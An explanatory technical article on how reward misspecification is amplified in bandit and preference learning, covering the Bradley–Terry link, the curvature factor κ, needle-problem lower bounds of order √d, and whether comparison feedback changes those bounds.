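# How the Bradley–Terry link function changes the amplification of reward misspecification in preference learning

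## What are the reward class, the link function and the regret in question?

Preference learning infers a numerical score, the reward, from people's choices between pairs of options. Developers use it to train AI language models. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict those picks, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is always slightly wrong. Part of the error comes from limited data and shrinks as more data are collected. Another part, called reward misspecification, does not shrink, because no reward function that the learner can represent matches the true one.

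Theorists have proved that a learner that picks actions using a slightly wrong reward model must sometimes lose far more than the model's error. Misspecification amplification occurs when the final loss, or prediction error, exceeds the model's error by a factor that more data does not remove. The proofs concern learners that observe rewards as numbers. Preference data record only which response won, and the standard model of preferences passes the difference in reward through an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Few published theorems treat misspecification and preference feedback together, so any account of how they interact has to combine separate results about each.

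### Bandits, reward classes and ε

The usual mathematical setting is the bandit problem, which *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári) describes as a game between a learner and an environment over a fixed number of rounds. In each round the learner chooses an action and receives its reward, without seeing what the other actions would have yielded. Regret is the total reward lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best action. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round goes to zero. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the learner is still losing reward through its choices at the end, as expected when the reward model has an error that data cannot correct.

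In a contextual bandit, the learner receives some information, called the context, before each choice. For example, an online shop should advertise a harness to a visitor who has just bought climbing shoes, but not to every visitor. For a language model, the context is the prompt, the actions are the possible responses, and the best response depends on the prompt. The learner's choices don't affect later prompts, so the problem involves no long-term planning.

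The reward class is the set of reward functions that the learner is able to represent. It might contain every weighted sum of d measured features of a response, or every function that a neural network of a certain size can compute. Write r* for the true reward. Reward misspecification, ε, is the largest gap, over all actions, between r* and the best function in the class:

ε = min over r in the class of max over actions |r*(action) − r(action)|.

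*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) measures the error this way for weighted sums of d features. It proves that the resulting loss can reach about √d times ε unless the learner tries an enormous number of actions. Because ε is the worst-case error, one badly modelled response among a million is enough to set its value.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 5, 4.6 and 0. The learner's only feature is whether a response answers the question. Both a and b do, and c does not, so every function in the learner's class gives a and b the same reward. The best it can do is to give 4.8 to both and 0 to c, which makes ε equal to 0.2. If the learner settles on b, it loses 0.4 in every round, or twice ε. This factor is small, but the lower bounds matter because their factor grows with the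 complexity of the reward class.

### From ratings to comparisons

People cannot reliably give a response an absolute score, such as 4.6. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues made the same point about the taste of food and the quality of search results, which have no natural scale but are easy to compare. They proposed the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two actions per round and observes only a noisy comparison between them. In the contextual version, the learner receives a prompt, picks two responses, and observes one bit indicating which was preferred.

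To learn rewards from such bits, the learner needs a link function: a curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the logistic curve. If u is the reward gap, meaning the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, then

P(first response wins) = σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

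The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the canonical reward model from this formula. Training searches for the log-loss fit, the reward function in the class that makes the observed preferences most likely under the Bradley–Terry model.

*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) gives a standard interpretation of the logistic link. A judge perceives each response's reward with some random noise and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a longer tail on one side, the winning probabilities are exactly logistic. Gaussian noise gives a slightly different curve, so choosing the logistic link means making an assumption about how people err.

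Only the gap between rewards enters the formula, so adding a constant to every reward changes no preference. Rewards of 5, 4.6 and 0 produce the same data as rewards of 105, 104.6 and 100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that the preferences stay the same if the learner adds a different constant for each prompt. Doubling every reward, however, doubles the gaps and makes the verdicts more certain. The model therefore fixes the unit of reward, so a gap of 1 always means the better response wins about 73% of the time. An ε of 0.2 is in the same unit.

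For the three responses, the formula gives:

- a beats b with probability σ(0.4), about 0.599
- a beats c with probability σ(5), about 0.9933
- b beats c with probability σ(4.6), about 0.9900

The last two numbers are almost equal. In a thousand comparisons of each pair, c would win about 7 times against a and about 10 times against b, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. A learner that saw only comparisons with c could infer that a and b are both much better than c, but would have very little evidence about which of them to choose.

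### The slope of the link and the curvature factor κ

The slope of the logistic curve, σ'(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), measures how much a small change in the reward gap changes the winning probability. The slope falls quickly as the gap grows.

| Reward gap u | σ(u) | Slope σ'(u) | 1/σ'(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

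A comparison at the bottom of the table is saturated, meaning the reward gap is so large that the outcome is almost certain and the link is almost flat. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that observing such a comparison gives the learner almost no information, because an estimate of the gap can be far from the truth and still predict nearly the same outcome.

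The last column converts an error in probability into an error in reward. If the learner's estimate of the winning probability is off by a small amount p, its estimate of the reward gap is off by roughly p/σ'(u). The curvature factor κ is the largest value of 1/σ'(u) over the reward gaps that can occur. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) points out that κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If rewards range from −S to S, κ is about e^(2S), which is already above 22,000 at S = 5.

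One bad response is enough to make κ large. With only a and b, the largest reward gap is 0.4 and κ is about 4.2. Adding c raises κ to about 150, and a further response with reward −5 would raise it to 22,000. So κ is determined by the pair with the largest reward gap, which a sensible learner may seldom compare.

Some papers define κ the other way round. In *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020), κ is the smallest slope of the link function, and in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), it is a lower bound on the derivative. Their bounds contain 1/κ where Ben Yahmed and colleagues would write κ. A reader who compares the formulas without converting them will wrongly conclude that flat links help.

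### Regret when the learner picks two responses

A learner that picks a pair needs a definition of regret for pairs. The usual one is the average shortfall of the two responses. If the best response to the prompt has reward r_best and the chosen responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the round costs

r_best − (r₁ + r₂)/2.

The regret is therefore 0.2 for comparing a with b, 2.5 for a with c, and 2.7 for b with c. Only comparing a with itself has zero regret, and it gives the learner no information. Zhang and colleagues use the sum of the two shortfalls instead of the average, so their regret is twice as large.

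Weak regret counts only the shortfall of the better response, so comparing a with c gives a weak regret of 0 and comparing b with c gives 0.4. It suits a service in which the user sees two responses and keeps the better one. Weak regret can never exceed average regret, so any upper bound on average regret also applies to it. Bengs and colleagues proved that, for rewards that are linear in known features, worst-case weak regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, the same order as the known lower bound for average regret.

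Regret can be measured in winning probabilities or in reward units. Yue and colleagues used winning probabilities, measuring how much more often than half the time the best response would beat the chosen ones. Saha and Gopalan showed that this agrees with average regret in reward units up to constant factors, but in their setting rewards span a narrow range. Over a wide range the two can diverge. The best response, a, beats c with probability 0.9933, an excess of 0.493 over one half. If the reward of c falls from 0 to −5, the shortfall in reward doubles from 5 to 10, but the excess rises only to just under 0.5. A regret in probabilities can therefore hide the flatness of the link function that makes κ large. Zhang and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues avoided an exponential dependence on the reward range by adopting a preference-based regret. The amplification bounds for observed rewards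 are stated in lost reward, so a fair comparison with them has to use the same unit.

### Three ways for the learner to be wrong

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused sources of error: a finite sample, a limited class of scores, and preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce.

Estimation error comes from having too few comparisons. By a rough normal approximation, about 100 direct comparisons of a with b put a's winning rate two standard errors above one half. To separate a from b equally well through their records against c, the learner needs about 6,200 comparisons of each with c. Saturation increases the number of comparisons needed, but with enough of them the learner can still separate a from b.

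Even unlimited data does not fix reward misspecification. The learner that must give a and b the same reward could see unlimited comparisons of either with c and still fit the wrong reward. If all the comparisons involve a, the log-loss fit gives both good responses a reward of 5 relative to c. If all of them involve b, it gives both 4.6, and an even mixture gives about 4.78. The error therefore depends on which pairs are compared. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that misspecification can do further harm in DPO, Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example, which has three responses and a model with one adjustable parameter, DPO on unlimited clean data makes the model favour the second-best response and earn less reward on average than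 before training.

Link misspecification is a difference between the link that generates the preferences and the one that the learner assumes. In a simple case from *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the true link is linear but the learners assume a logistic one, and most of them perform much worse as a result. This error remains even if the reward class is perfect. Wills and colleagues give a test that doesn't require knowing the rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a win, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the reward gap, so they must be additive. If they are 0.4 for a over b and 4.6 for b over c, they must be 5 for a over c. When real preferences violate this, no reward function in any class can fit them exactly through the logistic link.

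Most theory of dueling bandits assumes the last two problems away. Ben Yahmed et al. and Zhang et al. both require the true reward to lie in the class, which sets ε to zero, and both assume the logistic link. Their theorems describe how κ affects estimation error, but not how it affects an ε that never goes away. The open question is whether replacing ratings with comparisons multiplies a fixed ε by more or by less, and there are intuitive reasons to expect either. On the flat part of the curve, a reward error hardly changes the predicted comparison outcomes, so the data may leave a large error uncorrected. But a comparison also cancels any error that the two responses share, which a rating would have kept.

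## How much does optimization amplify reward error when rewards are observed directly?

Theorists have mostly settled how much optimization amplifies a fixed reward error when rewards are observed directly, which provides a baseline for judging the effect of comparisons. For rewards modeled as weighted sums of d features, Lattimore and colleagues proved that an error of ε can make a loss of about √d times ε unavoidable, and that a well-designed learner need not lose much more, up to logarithmic factors. They adapted the lower bound from a 2019 argument about reinforcement learning by Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang.

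### A needle among nearly orthogonal features

There are k actions. Each has a known feature vector with d entries and an unknown reward, which the learner can observe only by trying the action. For now, there is no noise, so one try reveals the reward exactly. The learner can stop at any time, but it must then name an action whose reward is within δ of the best.

The first case has no features. One of the k actions, the needle, has reward 1 and the other k − 1 have reward 0. A failed try rules out only the action just tried. If the needle's position is random, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the learner's search order, so the learner needs (k+1)/2 tries on average to find it.

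Features ought to help a great deal. If rewards were exactly linear in 1,000 features, 1,000 well-chosen tries would determine all the weights, even with a million actions. A small ε can destroy this advantage, and the reason is geometric. Only d vectors in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, and much larger values are very rare. Lattimore and colleagues use a precise version, which follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about fitting many points into few dimensions. There are k vectors of length 1 whose pairwise inner products all lie between −ε and ε, as long as

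d ≥ 8 log(k)/ε²,

where log is the natural logarithm, here and below.

Now let these vectors be the features. For any choice of needle, the linear function whose weights are the needle's own feature vector equals 1 at the needle, because the vector has length 1, and lies between −ε and ε at every other action. The needle reward is 1 at the needle and 0 elsewhere, so it is within ε of this linear function everywhere. Since this holds for all k possible needles, a learner that knows only that the reward is within ε of linear can't exclude any of them in advance. Each failed try still excludes just one, so the learner needs about k/2 tries, the same as without features.

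The errors are harmful because they cancel a signal. If the reward were exactly linear, each wrong action would have a reward slightly above or below zero, and together these small rewards would identify the needle. In the needle problem, the misspecification exactly cancels each of them, so a linear fit to any number of wrong actions returns zero weights. Heuristically, errors of the same size but with random signs would average out like noise.

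The needle need not pay 1. If it pays δ, the best weights shrink by the same factor, and the linear function misses by at most δ times the largest inner product. Inner products of up to ε/δ are then small enough, and a looser limit leaves room for more vectors. Solving for the number of actions gives the published bound. For any δ > ε, there are features for which the learner needs at least

½ · exp( (d−1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

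tries to guarantee an action within δ of the best. For d = 1000 the formula gives:

| Loss the learner accepts (δ) | Minimum number of tries |
|---|---|
| 2ε | 18 trillion |
| 3ε | 530,000 |
| 5ε | 74 |
| 10ε | 2 |

So a learner cannot achieve a loss below 2ε, but the bound does not meaningfully restrict one that accepts a loss of 10ε.

Fixing the number of actions k and solving for the loss gives δ = ε·√((d−1)/(8 log k)). With d = 1000, k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05, log k is about 13.8, the square root is about 3, and δ is about 0.15. A linear function then predicts all million rewards to within 0.05, yet the learner must try about 500,000 actions to find the only one whose reward is 0.15 instead of 0. The amplification factor is about 3, well below √1000 ≈ 32, because the formula divides √(d−1) by √(8 log k), which is about 10.5. With a million actions, the factor reaches 10 only at about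 11,000 features.

### From tries to regret

A bandit learner pays for its search. It loses δ in every round before it first tries the needle, and until then its observations have the same distribution wherever the needle is, even with noise. Averaging over the k positions, the needle stays untried for at least min(T, k−1)/2 of the T rounds. With a factor of two to spare, this gives

regret ≥ ε · √((d−1)/(8 log k)) · min(T, k−1)/4.

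The bound includes a spare constant factor for safety, because Lattimore and colleagues' printed theorem ends in min(T, (k−1)/2), which is slightly more than the averaging argument proves when T is close to k/2. The constant doesn't affect how the bound scales.

Suppose the learner in the example has 100,000 rounds. Its best plan is to try a new action every time, and a short calculation shows that it still expects to spend about 95,000 rounds without the needle. That costs about 14,300 in total, or 0.14 per round, nearly three times ε. (The displayed bound, with its looser constant, guarantees a loss of about 3,760.)

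The factor min(T, k−1) matters more than the constant. Once T passes k, a learner can have tried every action and no longer needs the features, so the regret in this problem can stop growing. The amplification is therefore a problem for learners that have fewer rounds than actions, as a language model always does when it chooses among all possible responses to a prompt.

The features in the construction are fairly ordinary, since drawing them at random from a sphere produces a suitable set with non-negligible probability. Other features can be harmless. If every feature is zero, for example, all rewards lie within ε of zero and any action is within 2ε of the best. The pattern of errors is contrived, because it has to hide one particular action. The bound therefore concerns what a learner can guarantee, not how often real reward models go wrong in this way.

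### A good experimental design limits the loss to order √d

The positive result is for a learner that tries a small, carefully selected set of actions and fits the weights by least squares. The selection matters because the fit has to extrapolate to untried actions. Suppose d = 100, and the learner tries 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If each reward is ε above the best linear function, every fitted weight is too high by ε. Another action has all 100 features equal to 0.1, so its feature vector also has length 1. Its predicted reward is 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε above the best linear function. If its true reward is ε below that function, the total error is 11ε, or (1 + √d)ε, even though no true reward deviates from the function by more than ε.

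Lattimore and colleagues show that, for any features, a good experimental design keeps the error from getting much worse than this. A design specifies the proportion ρ(a) of trials given to each action a. The matrix G = Σ ρ(a) a aᵀ measures how thoroughly the design covers each direction, and bᵀG⁻¹b is larger the further an action b extends in directions the design covers poorly. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best design makes the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b over all actions equal to d. If that value is allowed to reach 2d, the learner needs to try at most 4d log log d + 16 different actions.

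The errors at the tried actions, each at most ε, can shift the prediction at b by at most

ε · Σ ρ(a) |bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε · √(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε√(2d).

The first step holds because an average of absolute values never exceeds the square root of the average square, and the second follows from the property of the design. The reward of b can also deviate from the linear function by up to ε, so every prediction is within ε + ε√(2d) of the true reward. A learner that takes the action with the highest prediction loses at most twice this amount, because its predictions for that action and for the best action can both be off.

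With 1,000 features, the design needs about 7,750 tries, regardless of the number of actions, and guarantees a loss of at most 91ε. At ε = 0.05 that limit is 4.6, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss then can't exceed 1 anyway. The upper and lower bounds on the factor multiplying ε are both of order √d, up to logarithms, but in this example the upper bound is 91 and the lower bound is 3, so the theorems don't give a precise factor for a particular system.

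Part of the uncertainty comes from covering all possible features at once. Lattimore and colleagues also define a measure, λ, for a given set of features and a budget of q tries. It is the largest value that a linear function of the features can reach on any action if it stays between −1 and 1 on q chosen actions, with those actions chosen to make λ as small as possible. No learner with q tries can guarantee an estimate of every reward to within ε(1 + λ), but some learner can guarantee estimates to within any error larger than ε(1 + 2λ). They have no matching lower bound for the easier task of finding one good action.

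For noisy rewards they use an elimination algorithm that works in episodes of doubling length. In each episode the learner computes a near-optimal design for the surviving actions, tries them in those proportions, fits the weights, and drops the actions whose predicted rewards trail the leader by too much. If the rewards span a range of at most 1, the regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

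√(dT log(kT)) + ε√d · T · log T.

The first term is estimation error, and its contribution per round goes to zero as T grows. The second comes from misspecification and adds about ε√d in every round. It has a factor of log T because the learner is not given ε, so in each episode it may drop the best surviving action and keep one that is about ε√d worse. A learner that is given ε can use a more lenient threshold and avoid the logarithm.

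With contexts, the available actions change from round to round, so elimination is no longer suitable. The usual alternative is LinUCB, which picks the action with the highest plausible reward under an exactly linear model. Lattimore and colleagues give an example where LinUCB fails however small ε is. The true weights are ½ and −½. In the first half of the rounds, the learner has no choice and alternates between the actions (ε, 0) and (0, ε). Under a linear model, their rewards would be ε/2 and −ε/2, but errors of size ε reverse the signs, so LinUCB learns the weights −½ and ½. In the second half, it must choose between (2, 1), which is worth ½, and an action worth 0. It predicts −½ for the first, so given enough rounds it takes the second every time and loses ½ per round. LinUCB's amplification factor therefore has no upper limit.

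Their fix adds a bonus to each action, equal to the largest shift in its prediction that errors of size ε in the past data could have caused, so it again requires knowing ε. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* by combining several copies of a base algorithm. Their regret is of order d√T + ε√d·T up to logarithms, and they call the second term the "price of misspecification". They also replace the worst-case ε with an average over rounds, so a few badly modelled prompts weaken the guarantee less.

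A similar bound holds for nonlinear reward classes. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) replaces d with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each reward remains uncertain after the learner has seen the earlier ones. Misspecification then adds ε times the square root of that dimension to the bound in each round. For rewards that are a known curve applied to a linear score, the paper's bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes. This suggests that a curve with nearly flat stretches might amplify misspecification more, but it is only an upper bound.

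### Average accuracy does not reveal the problem

Supervised learning has no √d factor, which can make the bandit result look suspicious. Lattimore and colleagues note that when training and test actions come from the same fixed distribution, the average squared error of least squares on n examples is of order d/n + ε², under mild conditions. As n grows, the d/n term vanishes, leaving an error of order ε² that does not grow with d.

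This is because least squares minimizes the average squared error. Some linear function is within ε everywhere, so the best fit has an average squared error of at most ε². But the fit can still be very accurate on most actions and very wrong on a few. An error of 10ε on 1% of the actions contributes as much to the average as an error of ε on all of them.

In the needle problem with a million actions, a model that predicts zero everywhere has an error of 0.15 on one action and no error on the rest. Its root-mean-square error is 0.00015, hundreds of times smaller than ε. By this usual measure the model is excellent, but it fails to identify the only action worth taking. In general, a learner that maximizes predicted reward doesn't sample actions as the test set does. It picks the actions with the highest predictions, which are more likely than others to be too high.

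### When the best action stands out

Amplification is harmless if it never changes which action looks best. Let Δ be the reward gap between the best action and the second-best. The learner picks the best action if every prediction is accurate to well within Δ. Misspecification can distort predictions by about ε√d, so the threshold between harmless and harmful misspecification should lie near ε ≈ Δ/√d.

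Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, proved this up to logarithmic factors, taking Δ as the smallest positive gap in any round. Below this threshold, their learner has a total regret of order d²/Δ with high probability, however many rounds it plays. Every observation carries an error of up to ε, and these errors can accumulate in the same direction, so the learner ignores most of its data and fits only the rounds in which the chosen action's features were still poorly explored. The number of those rounds stays near d²/Δ², which keeps the accumulated error bounded. This algorithm requires Δ as an input, but they also show that an older one, SupLinUCB, achieves regret of the same order without it.

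Above the threshold, the lower bound comes from an adapted needle construction. If ε is at least 3Δ·√(8 log(k)/(d−1)) and the learner has no more rounds than there are actions, its regret grows in proportion to ΔT. With more rounds than actions, the features bring no improvement over an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores them. The constants again leave a wide gap between the lower bound and the guarantee. For 1,000 features and a million actions, the lower bound begins at about ε = Δ, while the guarantee requires ε below Δ/63, and its logarithmic factor reduces that limit further.

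Their experiments suggest that the threshold is stricter than necessary for real data. In one, the learner had to pick the cat from a cat picture and a dog picture, using 512 features from an image network. The gap was 1, so the threshold Δ/√d was about 0.044. They varied ε by keeping only the pictures that a linear function could score to within that error. SupLinUCB's regret still levelled off at ε = 0.1, more than twice the threshold. At ε = 0.5, no setting of their own algorithm did as well as at the smaller errors.

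An older result concerns larger errors. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with the optimal regret of order d√T on all linear problems must have regret proportional to T on some problem where a single action departs from linearity. To keep its regret that low on a linear problem, the algorithm can play bad actions only about d√T times. If there are about √T bad actions, it must play at least one of them no more than a constant number of times. Consider a second problem that is identical except that this action's reward is raised until it is the best. The algorithm has hardly any observations that could distinguish the two problems, so with constant probability it plays as it did in the first and loses reward in nearly every round.

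Unlike in the needle problem, the changed reward here is comparable in size to the loss. The theorem therefore shows a tradeoff between efficiency on linear problems and robustness, but it does not show a small error growing by a factor of √d. Testing for linearity is also not an easy way to avoid this tradeoff. Ghosh and colleagues propose a learner that samples d + 1 actions, predicts the last from the others, and stops using the features if the prediction fails. This test works when most actions deviate from linearity, but it will almost certainly miss the deviation if only one action does.

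They also give an example with two actions, in which a learner gets stuck without any search problem. The features are 1 and 2, so under a linear model the second reward is always twice the first. Suppose the true rewards are −0.2 and 0.5. The best linear fit has weight 0.1, so ε is 0.3. If LinUCB (called OFUL in their paper) plays the first action for long enough, it estimates the weight as −0.2, predicts −0.4 for the second action, and keeps playing the first. It loses 0.7 per round, more than twice ε, and more data from the first action only narrow its confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

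In real data, a linear model can be this far off for some actions. Ghosh and colleagues grouped search-ranking data from Yahoo into 500 actions with 50 features and an average reward of 1.13. A linear regression had an average error of 0.15, but its worst-case error, which is the relevant one for ε, was 0.67.

### When the training data come from other actions

The √d bounds apply to a learner that chooses which actions to try. Often the learner must instead use a fixed dataset, and amplification then depends on coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the actions that the final policy chooses. One measure of coverage is the density ratio C, the largest factor by which any action is more common under the final policy than in the training data. If the policy always picks an action that made up 1% of the data, C is 100.

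*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that even with unlimited data, the average squared error of least squares on the new distribution can come arbitrarily close to C·ε², or √C·ε in reward units. A standard argument gives an upper bound of the same order, so the worst-case amplification for least squares is known up to a constant factor.

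The example uses two functions. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true value is ½ everywhere. The first function is ½ + ε everywhere, so its error is always ε. The second is correct except between 0 and 1/C, where its error is slightly less than √C·ε. The final policy visits only inputs between 0 and 1/C.

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the second function can be wrong by 0.49 on 1% of the inputs. Its average squared error in training is 0.0024, against 0.0025 for the first function, so least squares selects it, and more data make that selection more certain. On the inputs that the policy visits, however, its squared error is 0.24, about 96 times that of the first function. Blending the two functions reduces this error, but the best blend for the training data still has a squared error of ¼(√C + 1)²ε² on those inputs, or about 30ε² here.

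The class does contain a function that is accurate everywhere, so a different fitting rule might find it. Amortila and colleagues call theirs disagreement-based regression. It compares each candidate f with every rival g, but only on the inputs where their predictions differ by at least 3ε:

minimize over f the maximum over g of the average of 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ 3ε} · [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²].

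The indicator 1{…} equals 1 where the two functions disagree by that much and 0 elsewhere. In the example, they differ by only 0.05 on 99% of the inputs, which is below the threshold of 0.15, so the rule excludes the inputs where the bad function had its advantage. On the remaining 1%, they differ by 0.44 and the bad function is far worse, so the rule picks the good one.

The general argument is similar. Let g be the function in the class that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever f differs from g by at least 3ε, f is further from the truth than g, so the comparison can't favor f there. Wherever they differ by less, f is within 4ε of the truth. The squared error under any new distribution is therefore at most 17ε², plus an estimation term of order C·log(size of the class)/n that vanishes as the number of examples n grows. The learner doesn't need to know the new distribution, and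 a variant of the rule works without knowledge of ε.

The indicator makes the objective discontinuous and non-convex, and Amortila and colleagues write that the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. They ran no experiments and leave open how common this kind of amplification is in practice. The guarantee depends on measuring ε as a worst-case error. If only the average training error is small, the class might contain only the bad function, and any rule that must choose from the class would then choose it.

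Disagreement-based regression removes an amplification that the needle bound makes unavoidable, but the two results are consistent because they allow different amounts of data. Suppose the training data cover a million actions evenly and the final policy always takes the needle. Then C is a million, and the estimation term becomes small only when the number of examples is well above a million. By that point the learner has probably tried the needle. With linear features, a good design achieves coverage of order d in place of C, which takes far fewer examples, but it covers only the directions in feature space and may never include the needle. Amortila and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning. A learner can avoid the amplification with a reasonable amount of data when the density ratio is bounded, but when only the weaker, feature-based coverage holds, the earlier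 lower bounds still apply and an error of order ε times the square root of the coverage is unavoidable.

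## Do these lower bounds still hold when the learner sees only comparisons?

The lower bounds, including their √d factor, still hold when the learner sees only comparisons. Ben Yahmed and colleagues concluded that preference feedback is as statistically efficient as direct reward feedback, but their theorem covers only estimation error. For a fixed ε, the answer follows from two short derivations, one that turns rewards into comparisons and one that turns comparisons back into rewards. Both use published results, but neither is a published theorem about misspecification.

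### Turning rewards into comparisons

Half of any lower bound on reward look-ups is also a lower bound on comparisons, because a learner that can look up exact rewards can simulate human judges. Whenever a comparison-based algorithm requests a comparison of a with b, the reward learner looks up r(a) and r(b) and reports that a is preferred with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). These answers have the same distribution as real preferences, so the algorithm finds a good action exactly as often as it would with human judges. Each comparison takes at most two look-ups, so an algorithm that succeeds with m comparisons yields a reward learner that succeeds with at most 2m look-ups.

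In the needle problem, one of k actions pays δ and the rest pay 0, yet a linear function fits every reward to within ε. The bound of about k/2 tries that Lattimore and colleagues proved applies to learners that never fail. A preference learner can't meet that standard, because its data are coin tosses and an unlucky run can always mislead it. The bound therefore has to cover learners that succeed only with some constant probability, which takes one more step. If the needle's position is random, a reward learner with q look-ups has q chances to hit the needle and one final guess, so it succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/k. Setting q = 2m shows that a preference learner with an even chance of success needs

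m ≥ k/4 − 1/2

comparisons. With a million actions, that is about 250,000. A learner that makes fewer will more often than not miss the needle and lose δ, which is about 3ε with 1,000 features, the same as for observed rewards. Moving to comparisons changes the amount of data in the bound by a factor of two and leaves the amplification factor alone.

The derivation doesn't use the shape of the logistic curve, so it works for any link function that the person running the simulation can compute, including Gaussian and linear ones. It also works when people rank K responses at a time. The simulation then takes K look-ups per ranking, and the learner needs about k/(2K) rankings.

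### The needle problem as a set of coin tosses

Ordinary actions all have reward 0, so when two of them are compared, each wins with probability 1/2. Only a pair that contains the needle is informative, and with δ = 0.15 the needle wins just 53.7% of the time. A pair drawn at random from a million actions contains the needle with probability 2 in a million. If rewards were exactly linear, the other comparisons would also be slightly uneven, but the misspecification cancels that signal, as it does for a learner that sees rewards.

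The count of k/4 is therefore far too low for the logistic link. The person in the simulation recognizes the needle at the first look-up, whereas a preference learner sees only a slight bias in the outcomes of comparisons. The count is closer to the number needed when the link is so steep that the better action always wins and equally good actions each win half the time. A learner could then split the actions into pairs and repeat each comparison until the outcomes disagree, which shows that neither action is the needle. That takes three comparisons per ordinary pair on average, or about 3k/4 in total before the learner reaches the needle.

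A direct calculation gives a more realistic count for the logistic link. Consider a world in which every reward is 0, so that every comparison is a fair coin. Only comparisons that include the needle can distinguish the needle problem from this world. Each of them adds log cosh(δ/2), which is at most δ²/8, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well data separate two hypotheses. Over m comparisons, the average action appears at most 2m/k times. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently a learner can behave in two worlds that its data barely separate, then gives

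P(success) ≤ 1/k + δ√(m/(8k)),

averaged over the needle's position. For an even chance of success, the learner needs about 2k/δ² comparisons, or nearly 90 million in the example.

Most of this increase comes from noise in general, so it would also occur with noisy ratings. By the same calculation, a learner who sees rewards with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 needs about k/δ² tries, half as many as the learner who sees comparisons. Every reward gap in this example is 0 or 0.15, so all the comparisons fall on the steepest part of the logistic curve. The needle bound shows that comparisons do not remove the √d factor, but it cannot show whether the flat part of the curve does additional harm.

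### Regret when each round uses two actions

Chan and colleagues published a lower bound that fits pairs closely. Their learner picks P actions in each round before seeing any of the P rewards, and its total regret on a noise-free needle problem is at least of order

ε · √((d−1)/log k) · min(TP, k−1).

With P = 2, the learner picks a pair and sees both rewards exactly. Tossing the coin turns those two rewards into one comparison, so the bound also holds for preference learners. Chan and colleagues add the shortfalls of all P actions, so the average regret of a pair is half their total.

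The calculation with fair coins gives explicit constants. It limits the share of the learner's choices that can go to the needle, which leads to

average regret ≥ δT · (1 − 1/k − δ√(T/(8k))).

Over 100,000 rounds, the example's largest possible regret is about 15,030, and the bound for comparisons guarantees at least 14,780. A learner with exact rewards could expect to lose about 14,300, so comparisons make only a small difference at this horizon. They matter more over longer horizons, because with exact rewards the losses can stop after a million rounds, but the bound for comparisons still guarantees an average loss of at least δ/2 per round over the first 88 million.

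The same bound holds for weak regret, which counts only the better response of each pair, but with 2/k in place of 1/k. The factor changes because showing two responses at once only doubles the chance of including the needle.

### Why the simulation needs exact rewards

If the look-ups were noisy, the person would compute σ of the wrong gap, and the errors would not average out because the link is curved. For example, a true gap of 2 should give a winning probability of 0.88, but if each look-up has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the simulated probability averages about 0.82. The algorithm would then receive preferences from a flatter link than the one it was built for.

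Using exact rewards also limits which lower bounds can transfer. If there are only two actions, with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, two exact look-ups are enough to identify the better one, so the simulation shows only that a preference learner needs at least one comparison. But the better action wins only 50.25% of comparisons, and a learner needs about 160,000 of them for that win rate to be two standard errors above one half. All the difficulty of this problem comes from noise, which exact look-ups remove. The needle problem is suitable because it remains hard when the rewards are exact.

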